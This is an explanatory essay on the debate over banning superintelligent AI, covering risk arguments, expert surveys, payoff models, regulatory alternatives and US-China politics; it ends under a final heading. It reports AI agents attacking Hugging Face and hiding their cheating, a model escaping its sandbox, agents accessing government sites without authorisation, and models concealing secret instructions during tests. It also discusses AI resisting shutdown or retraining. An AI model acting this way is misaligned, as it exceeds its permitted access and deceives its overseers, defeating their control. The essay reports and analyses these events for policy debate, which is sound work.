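
*The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's views, says the institute's researchers are uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

Events in 2026 moved other people towards the early end of that range. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), many forecasters brought their dates forward after a METR report that autumn. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and he wants a pause. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that experts think superintelligence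 may come as soon as 2027.

MIRI also expects AI to keep improving past the human level. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. If general AI leads quickly to superintelligence, a ban that covers only superintelligence would come too late, which is why MIRI's draft agreement would stop development earlier. Go is a favourable example, though, because its fixed rules and clear winner let a program improve by playing against itself, and most of science has no equivalent.

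*Pacing the Frontier* concerns AI that does AI research, which need not become a runaway process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that do most of the work of producing, checking and installing successive improvements, with little human direction. More AI participation in research does not demonstrate such a process. This seems right, since AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code while progress still depended on people choosing the experiments, or on the supply of chips. The paper also cites AI's limits on long, complex tasks, but this is a weaker argument because AI has been improving quickly at them.

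Supporters can accept the distinction, because they assume only that superintelligence may come soon. Scher and colleagues add that the longer governments wait for proof, the more likely it is that chips will have spread or that AI will already be speeding up its own development. Either would make an agreement harder to enforce.

### Why can't developers promise control?

A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can look for the line of code that causes it, but a modern AI model has no such lines. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the model's behaviour scores well, and nobody can read the result in any detail. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* compares this process to growing an organism.

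MIRI divides the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal for a system, and inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental difficulty and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training may likewise give a model a stand-in for the intended goal, and the two may lead to different behaviour only in situations that the developers never tried.

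MIRI argues that an AI with the wrong goal would be dangerous because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources. People who try to shut it down or retrain it would then be obstacles. This doesn't require anything like human desires. Nobody thinks the chess program Stockfish hates its opponents, but it pursues a win relentlessly and adapts whenever they interfere.

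Until 2026 most of the evidence for this came from laboratory tests. That year, Axios reports, more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face while looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Anthropic's models have manipulated people on the internet.

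Axios notes that some critics see talk of doom as hype for the AI industry. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), delivered on 23 September, Bengio said he understood the distrust but that many independent experts had validated the behaviour. Losing control of a product that then breaks into another firm is also an unlikely way for a company to advertise.

A better objection is that cheating on a task, as these agents did, falls far short of seizing power, and that developers may learn to prevent it as they have fixed other faults. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists the difficulty of alignment among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle. The agents did behave roughly as MIRI's theory predicts, treating the restrictions on them as obstacles to finishing the assignment. The incidents are therefore good evidence that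 capable agents do not reliably follow instructions, but weaker evidence that nobody could correct a superintelligence, since ordinary engineering might still make such behaviour rare.

### Would there be a second chance?

Engineers usually make new machines safe by watching early versions fail. MIRI argues that with superintelligence, the first serious failure may leave nobody able to try again. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler says alignment may be "one-strike-and-you're-out", and stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, do not think alignment is impossible. They think developers would need many attempts and would not get them.

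Practicing on weaker systems helps less than one might expect, because a weak system has no opportunity to take over. MIRI compares this to judging whether to trust someone with great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares developing superintelligence to the first atomic test in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the defence think tank RUSI. Before the 1945 test, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and the scientists who come closest to an estimate do not consider the risk negligible. Browne adds that a nuclear weapon can't copy itself or resist being switched off.

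Lawfare's other two questions bear on this premise. One is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The other, which may be the most important, is what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If capabilities grow in steps, people will see smaller failures first, and they may have other AI systems to help with defence. MIRI worries that observers will dismiss early attempts at deception because they are clumsy. Events in the summer of 2026 give some support to this worry. OpenAI released Astra soon after the Hugging Face attack, which was about as clear a warning as anyone could have expected.

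Supporters who cannot prove that an AI takeover would succeed argue instead from how much harm it would do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likelier one if it is severe enough. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry, among others, takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

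### What do AI researchers think the risk is?

Most of the numbers in this debate come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One version of the question was how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

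The exact wording of the question made little difference. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that each respondent who completed the survey answered two of four similar questions. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. Scher and colleagues report that 38% of those who answered one question put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at everything.

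A bigger problem is who answered the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Consistent answers across four questions don't address his complaint, since all four are about something like extinction. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people and only one in seven replied, so the respondents may also have been more worried than those who didn't. But even if every non-respondent would have put the risk at zero, the respondents' mean of 16.2% would still give an average of slightly over 2% across all 20,000.

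Selection can have a very large effect. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. Individual experts differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Bengio's estimate is 20% and Amodei's is 10–25%, while MIRI's research leaders put the figure above 90% unless governments intervene. These people do not all mean the same thing by "doom", and some include outcomes that humanity would survive.

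*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This weakens surveys of AI experts as evidence of the risk, because someone can be very good at machine learning without having thought much about losing control of AI. Yet the people who have given it the most thought often entered the field because they were worried. The surveys can't establish the true risk, but they do show that people who build AI commonly consider it substantial. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News.

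The 2023 answers are also old for this field. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That goes well beyond agreeing that a risk exists, though it is not the same as favouring a permanent ban.

### Why does everyone keep racing?

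*Pacing the Frontier* explains that each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Heads of the leading companies who believe even the lower estimates may therefore carry on. This is a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view and all end up worse off.

A simple example shows how this works. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers are invented:

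- If both hold back, they carry on with their present business, worth 10 to each.
- If one wins a race and keeps control of the result, it gets 40 and the other gets −10.
- A catastrophe costs each of them 100. The chance of one is 10% if a single developer races and 20% if both do, because rivals cut corners on safety.

A developer who races alone therefore expects 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26, and the one who holds back expects 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 100 = −19. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 100 = −8. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

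| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −19, 26 |
| **A races** | 26, −19 | −8, −8 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 26 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets −8 by racing and −19 by holding back. B is in the same position, so both race and get −8, although both would prefer the 10 they would each get if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't remove the incentive to race, because either developer could still gain 16 by breaking it. This fits the events of September 2026, when the heads of the leading companies agreed within hours that everyone should slow down.

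An enforceable agreement changes the payoffs. With an expected penalty of 20 for racing, a developer's payoff from racing is 6 if its rival holds back and −28 if the rival also races, so holding back is now the better choice in both cases. Any expected penalty above 16 would be enough, which means that if inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the penalty itself must exceed 32. Verification and punishment can partly replace each other, but no penalty works if inspectors catch nobody.

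The result depends on what developers believe about the risk. ControlAI argues that no human can win the race, because whoever builds a superintelligence hands control to it. A developer who fully accepted this would not expect the prize of 40 and would have no reason to race. With these payoffs, a developer who only partly accepted it would still prefer to hold back as long as its rival did, provided it put the risk of racing alone above about 21%. It might still race if it expected its rival to, so both would need reassurance, but inspections might then be more effective than threats. Persuading executives and governments that the danger is real could therefore achieve some of what a treaty would.

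Bengio disputes that the companies have no choice but to race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Security Council, though he added that nobody should count on them to do so. In an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he also rejects each company's claim that it must build the technology first because no one else would use it morally. He is right that the companies choose to race, and the table shows only why they are tempted to.

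Real developers also face more than two rivals, can change course many times and don't know the payoffs. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses the similar choice of whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same decision, and argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about likely outcomes.

### Why a ban and not licensing?

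Bengio himself proposes a licensing system in which developers would have to convince independent experts that an AI system was safe before training it and again before releasing it, much as makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors do. If nobody could do this for a superintelligence, licensing would amount to a ban, so the practical difference between the two policies depends on whether regulators can tell a good safety demonstration from a bad one. Scher and colleagues think they can't, because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI.

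A regulator would probably have to rely on tests, which supporters of a ban distrust. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, describes early signs of deception and situational awareness in frontier models, according to Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*. A model with situational awareness may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. MIRI cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model with secret instructions, and the model kept them secret during evaluations. Training a model not to show dangerous reasoning may only teach it to hide the reasoning. Tests of a finished model also come after someone has built it. Testing can itself be dangerous, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a safety exercise.

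However, the exercise did reveal the problem, and supporters of a conditional ban will eventually have to trust such evidence. FLI would lift its prohibition once scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely, which assumes that scientists will eventually be able to recognise a safe design. The disagreement with Bengio is then mostly about who bears the burden in the meantime and how much a regulator under pressure from large companies would allow.

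Supporters also argue that a ban would be easier to enforce because it sets a clear limit. Inspectors can count chips and arithmetic operations, but whether a model is safe enough is open to argument, and the developer knows far more about the model than the regulator does. This is a good argument for MIRI's limit on training compute, even though the limit would have to keep falling as methods improve. It is a much weaker argument for the Sanders and Casar bill, since a court would have to decide what counts as superintelligence or as a capacity to "deceive humans".

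Neither a ban nor a licence would remove the danger if it applied in only one country. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition, arguing that no state has an interest in a technology no one can control. Scher and colleagues put less faith in national action, because less cautious developers elsewhere would continue.

### The argument from consent

The payoff table covers only the two developers, who weigh a possible prize against a possible catastrophe, but the catastrophe would also affect billions of people who have no say in the decision. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said in the press release by Hardin, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Sanders objects to leaving the future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and Bengio told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should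 be made by us all".

This argument does not depend on a high estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% can still object to a few executives taking that risk on behalf of everyone else. The argument also explains why FLI's statement has a second condition, strong public buy-in, which would apply even after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

People impose risks on strangers all the time without asking them. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission, and airlines don't ask the people who live under their flight paths. Societies accept this because the risks are small, most people share in the benefits, and legislatures have set rules that voters can change. Superintelligence differs on at least the last point, since no legislature has authorised anyone to build it, and voters would no longer be able to change the rules after an irreversible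 failure.

The argument from consent supports holding a public decision, which might be to go ahead, so it doesn't justify a ban by itself. If Americans elected a Congress that approved of superintelligence, people in India or Nigeria would bear the risk without having agreed to it, so the argument requires some form of international decision. A worldwide ban would also bind people who had not agreed to it, including patients who might have hoped for cures from more advanced AI. Supporters can answer that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed.

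## What is the case against a ban, and what do opponents propose instead?

Some prominent opponents of a ban also fear losing control of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Supporters of a ban can point out that this leaves the decision to a company with a lot to lose by changing its mind. Other opponents doubt that the danger is real.

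### Warnings as a sales pitch

Several Republican senators think AI companies exaggerate the danger for gain. According to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw the warnings as "rent-seeking", meaning that giant companies want the government to lock in their dominance and keep out challengers. Rick Scott said businesses that ask for regulation don't want competition. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Trent says existential risk serves as marketing for Anthropic.

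The suspicion is reasonable because safety rules often have high fixed costs, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up can. The media scholar Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

But a rent-seeker would be unlikely to want a ban, and Anthropic and OpenAI both want to keep building. Doubts about their motives are a better argument against letting them write the safety rules than against a prohibition. People with no AI products to sell, such as Bengio, give the same warning. Scott himself told the industry that "you shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family", an argument a ban campaign could also make. However, MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models but forbid anyone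 to train a new one of similar strength, so it would protect today's leaders from newcomers at least as well as the rules Cruz has in mind.

More careful sceptics accept that the warnings are sincere but think they are wrong. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he argues that a more capable swarm that similarly disregarded its instructions could have been catastrophic. He fears that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast comes from an interested party, but it is specific enough that by September 2027 it should be clearer whether he was too pessimistic.

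### The problem of definition

Opponents also object to how a ban would be worded. Reason argues that the Sanders and Casar bill covers products already on sale, and a limit on training compute would soon be out of date.

Supporters can reply that much of the law rests on vague terms. The main American antitrust statute prohibits restraint of trade without defining it, and courts have spent more than a century deciding what it covers. A company unsure whether its next model was legal could also stay well below the legal limit. These arguments support licences and fines better than they support 20-year prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

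Opponents who prefer a slowdown also need a way to measure how far is too far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared metric, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the *N* words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

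A perplexity limit would not weaken over time as a compute limit does, because it applies to the model rather than the compute used to train it. Developers can also track perplexity during training and stop before they reach the limit. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning can later make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity, and the score depends on which text the testers choose. Still, if companies can agree on a measurable limit, a legislature could write the same limit into law.

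### What delay would cost

Amodei argues for continuing largely on medical grounds. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If he is right, people would die during every year of delay whom AI could have saved.

The results of 2026 support this hope better in mathematics than in medicine. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). In October, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and a physician approves every prescription for the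 first 100 patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026). Stronger AI may bring cures more slowly than the mathematics suggests, because a new drug needs years of trials in people, while a computer can check a proof in days.

Supporters add that a ban would not have to give up the gains already made. MIRI's draft would allow existing models to stay in use, and PauseAI would exempt narrow medical systems. The Sanders and Casar bill is stricter, because its precursor list might well outlaw the model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

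The longer a ban lasts, the more it must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile, and the threshold can be roughly estimated. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths from the first year of a ban onward, which is very generous to the opponents. A one-year ban would then result in 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented, or about 0.37% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If only those people count, the ban is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. A twenty-year ban would have to lower it by more than 7 points.

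Someone who accepts the median estimate of 5% from the survey of AI researchers could therefore justify a ban of nearly 14 years, but not 20, if it removed the whole risk. MIRI's estimate of over 90% would easily justify a 20-year ban. The justifiable ban would be longer if the calculation included future generations and shorter if it included lost wealth.

### Surveillance and the power of governments

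President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. A more developed version of this worry is that enforcing a ban would threaten a free society. To maintain it for decades, governments would have to know where every powerful chip was, what machine learning researchers were working on and eventually what people ran on their own computers. Officials would decide who could use an extremely valuable technology, and might be tempted to exempt themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman credit commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

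Supporters answer that the race concentrates power too, since anyone who controlled a superintelligence would hardly need other people's consent. Enforcement would also leave most people alone at first, because few private individuals own enough chips to need inspecting. As training methods improved, though, inspectors would have to move from data centres into offices and homes. Restricting research could slow those improvements and postpone the problem, but it would also be intrusive. The opponents are probably right about a ban lasting decades and mostly wrong about one lasting a few years.

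### Progress stored up during a pause

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman gave another reason not to wait. He argued that if general AI arrives early, there will be fewer spare chips for scaling it up, so the change is likely to be more gradual. Researchers call a stock of spare computing power an overhang. A pause could create an overhang if chipmakers kept selling chips and researchers kept publishing, and the first company to resume might then leap ahead.

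If the number of chips doubled and training efficiency improved 2.4-fold in each year of a three-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be equivalent to one about 110 times as large as the last run before the pause (2³ × 2.4³). Without a pause, developers would have reached the same scale in smaller steps and could have learned from each.

Chips would pile up only if someone still had a reason to buy them. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, expects the large cloud companies to "stop building data centers and just digest what they have" if progress slows (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). With no new chips, the jump in the example would be about 14-fold. Regulators could also raise the limit gradually at the end. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause that ends on a fixed date, such as the six-month pause FLI asked for in 2023,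 but a weaker one to a ban that officials lift in stages.

Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 for a different reason. He thought nobody would have known what to do with the time. He writes that studying alignment risks on the models of the time felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. By the same reasoning, researchers could learn even more from the models of 2028, but studying them would be more dangerous.

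### Harms that already exist

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued in a response to FLI's 2023 letter that talk of hypothetical future dangers distracts from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. Legislators have limited time, so hearings on extinction could displace hearings on fraud.

Worrying about an AI catastrophe doesn't seem to make ordinary people worry less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi describe three survey experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more in any case. The experiments didn't test whether the same is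 true of legislatures, where time is scarce. Some campaigners have responded to the objection by adopting the critics' causes, as in the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

### Testing, licensing and liability

Some people who take superintelligence seriously want something milder than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit, but he asked for "a more measured approach". The main alternatives are mandatory testing with incident reporting, licensing, liability and a coordinated slowdown.

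Of the alternatives to a ban, mandatory testing would change the least. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for uniform transparency rules and stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. Amodei's November outline for legislation, which followed a draft bill from Anthropic, goes further by including risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

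Testing before release does nothing about a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI has partly conceded this point in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's ideal is a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it acknowledges that making one as rigorous for AI will be hard.

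Licensing, which Bengio favours, is the only alternative that could keep superintelligence illegal indefinitely, but only if the regulator kept refusing to license it.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent its models from doing harm, and courts can award damages afterward without defining superintelligence. But no company can pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 trillion, but the owners' expected loss is only $5 billion. After an extinction, no lawsuit would be possible. Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a partial remedy. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed that a company had risked one too large to pay for, though this would work only if the smaller accident came first.

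| Measure | What it would stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reporting | Release of models that fail known tests, and concealment of accidents | Building and private use; models that behave well only during tests |
| Licensing | Any system whose developer can't convince the regulator | A mistaken or compliant regulator; developers abroad |
| Liability | Careless releases whose harm a court can trace and a company can pay for | Harm larger than the company's assets |
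| Coordinated slowdown | The most hurried steps, while everyone takes part | Superintelligence at a later date; companies that refuse or leave |
| International ban | All legal development in member states | Secret projects, states outside the agreement and better algorithms |

### The chief executives' slowdown

Companies could start a voluntary slowdown at once, without waiting for new laws. Legislatures act slowly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

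Altman was considering a slowdown before Amodei made his public call. At a staff meeting, he had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 11 September 2026). OpenAI was also short of computing power because so many people were using Astra, and it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. It may therefore have seemed to have less to lose than usual from a pause in training.

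Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He wrote that two things had persuaded him. AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
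2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing, he stressed, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Sunil, 2026, *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*). Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Luria told Fortune that the companies had announced no moratorium on training and that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

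The plan's first step also had a weakness. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator a company has invited in can report a problem but can't make the company stop.

The government declined to introduce the penalties. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence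 Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

### The antitrust question

American law lets a company slow down by itself, but competitors who agree to slow down together may be illegally restraining trade. Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said the work could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley, who had cosponsored a bill on testing advanced AI, had already said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

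On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies coordinated a slowdown, largely through their leaders' public exchange on 12 September, and that slower progress makes the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They trace the coordination to the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*.

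A few approving posts on social media seem to be weak evidence of a binding deal. But a real slowdown would need a detailed agreement with limits and dates. That agreement would give the subscribers who are suing much better evidence, so the lawsuit could deter companies from writing it. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements control its safety. That is an argument for legislation, and a ban passed by Congress would not require companies to make a private agreement.

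### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing and slowing work on Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI paused frontier training more widely and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment for testing it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons. Axios described a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Astra went on sale on 3 September, two days after those two weeks ended.

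The second pause began on 20 September, after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Training resumed on 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world in *OpenAI has the #2 model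 in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

A single company can pause its training. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training at short notice, then resumed and remained one of the leading developers. A pause ordered by a government would therefore be technically possible. OpenAI also had stronger containment after the second pause, which gives some support to Amodei's claim that developers can use extra time well.

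The evidence that voluntary restraint lasts is much weaker. The two pauses took about 25 days in total, roughly a seventh of the six-month American lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated, and the first covered only part of the training. Both pauses followed accidents, and OpenAI itself decided when to stop, which safeguards were enough and when to resume. Companies would lose far more customers, staff and investment in a halt of a year or more, and each would have a stronger reason to leave early.

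In October Altman described to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that pacing AI would prove difficult, and that getting every frontier developer to agree on a method would be harder still. On 30 November Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If governments set and enforced a low enough limit, it would come close to a ban.

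## Would the United States and China agree to a ban?

A ban that binds only some countries lets the others take the lead. If the United States stops and China does not, superintelligence still gets built, and China gets it first. People who think nobody could control a superintelligence have little reason to care who builds it, but they would still object that a one-sided ban only postpones the disaster.

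Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind the leading American one, so a two-year American ban would leave China about eighteen months ahead if Chinese companies kept up their pace. They might slow down without American models to learn from, but they would still make progress.

The Sanders and Casar bill is open to this objection because its pause would start immediately, while the treaty would come later, if at all. When he presented the bill, Casar said letting companies set limits by their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. That is a fair argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't address Chinese ones.

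### The American position

President Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before the sponsors unveiled the bill. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that he rejected any "globalist scheme" and compared people who fear AI to those who warn about global warming. He also refused to "stifle growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

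This is a harder obstacle than distrust. In the earlier payoff example, a mutual halt was worth 10 to each developer, winning a race 40, losing it −10 and a catastrophe −100. Suppose now that one developer is ahead and expects to win with probability *w*, and that it puts the chance of catastrophe at *c*. Its expected payoff from a race is

(1 − *c*)(50*w* − 10) − 100*c*

It prefers the race to a perfectly enforced halt whenever this is more than 10.

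| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Chance of winning above which racing looks better than a mutual halt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a leader's beliefs affect the choice. A leader who believes in a 20% risk would accept the halt unless almost certain to win. A leader who thinks the risk is a hoax, as Trump has called it, and who expects to win would reject a halt even if inspectors could guarantee China's compliance. Only a higher estimate of the risk or a lower estimate of the chance of winning could change that leader's mind.

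Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a ban with Xi Jinping, China's president. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor may think differently, but even a willing president would need two-thirds of the senators present to approve a formal treaty.

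### What Trump and Xi have agreed

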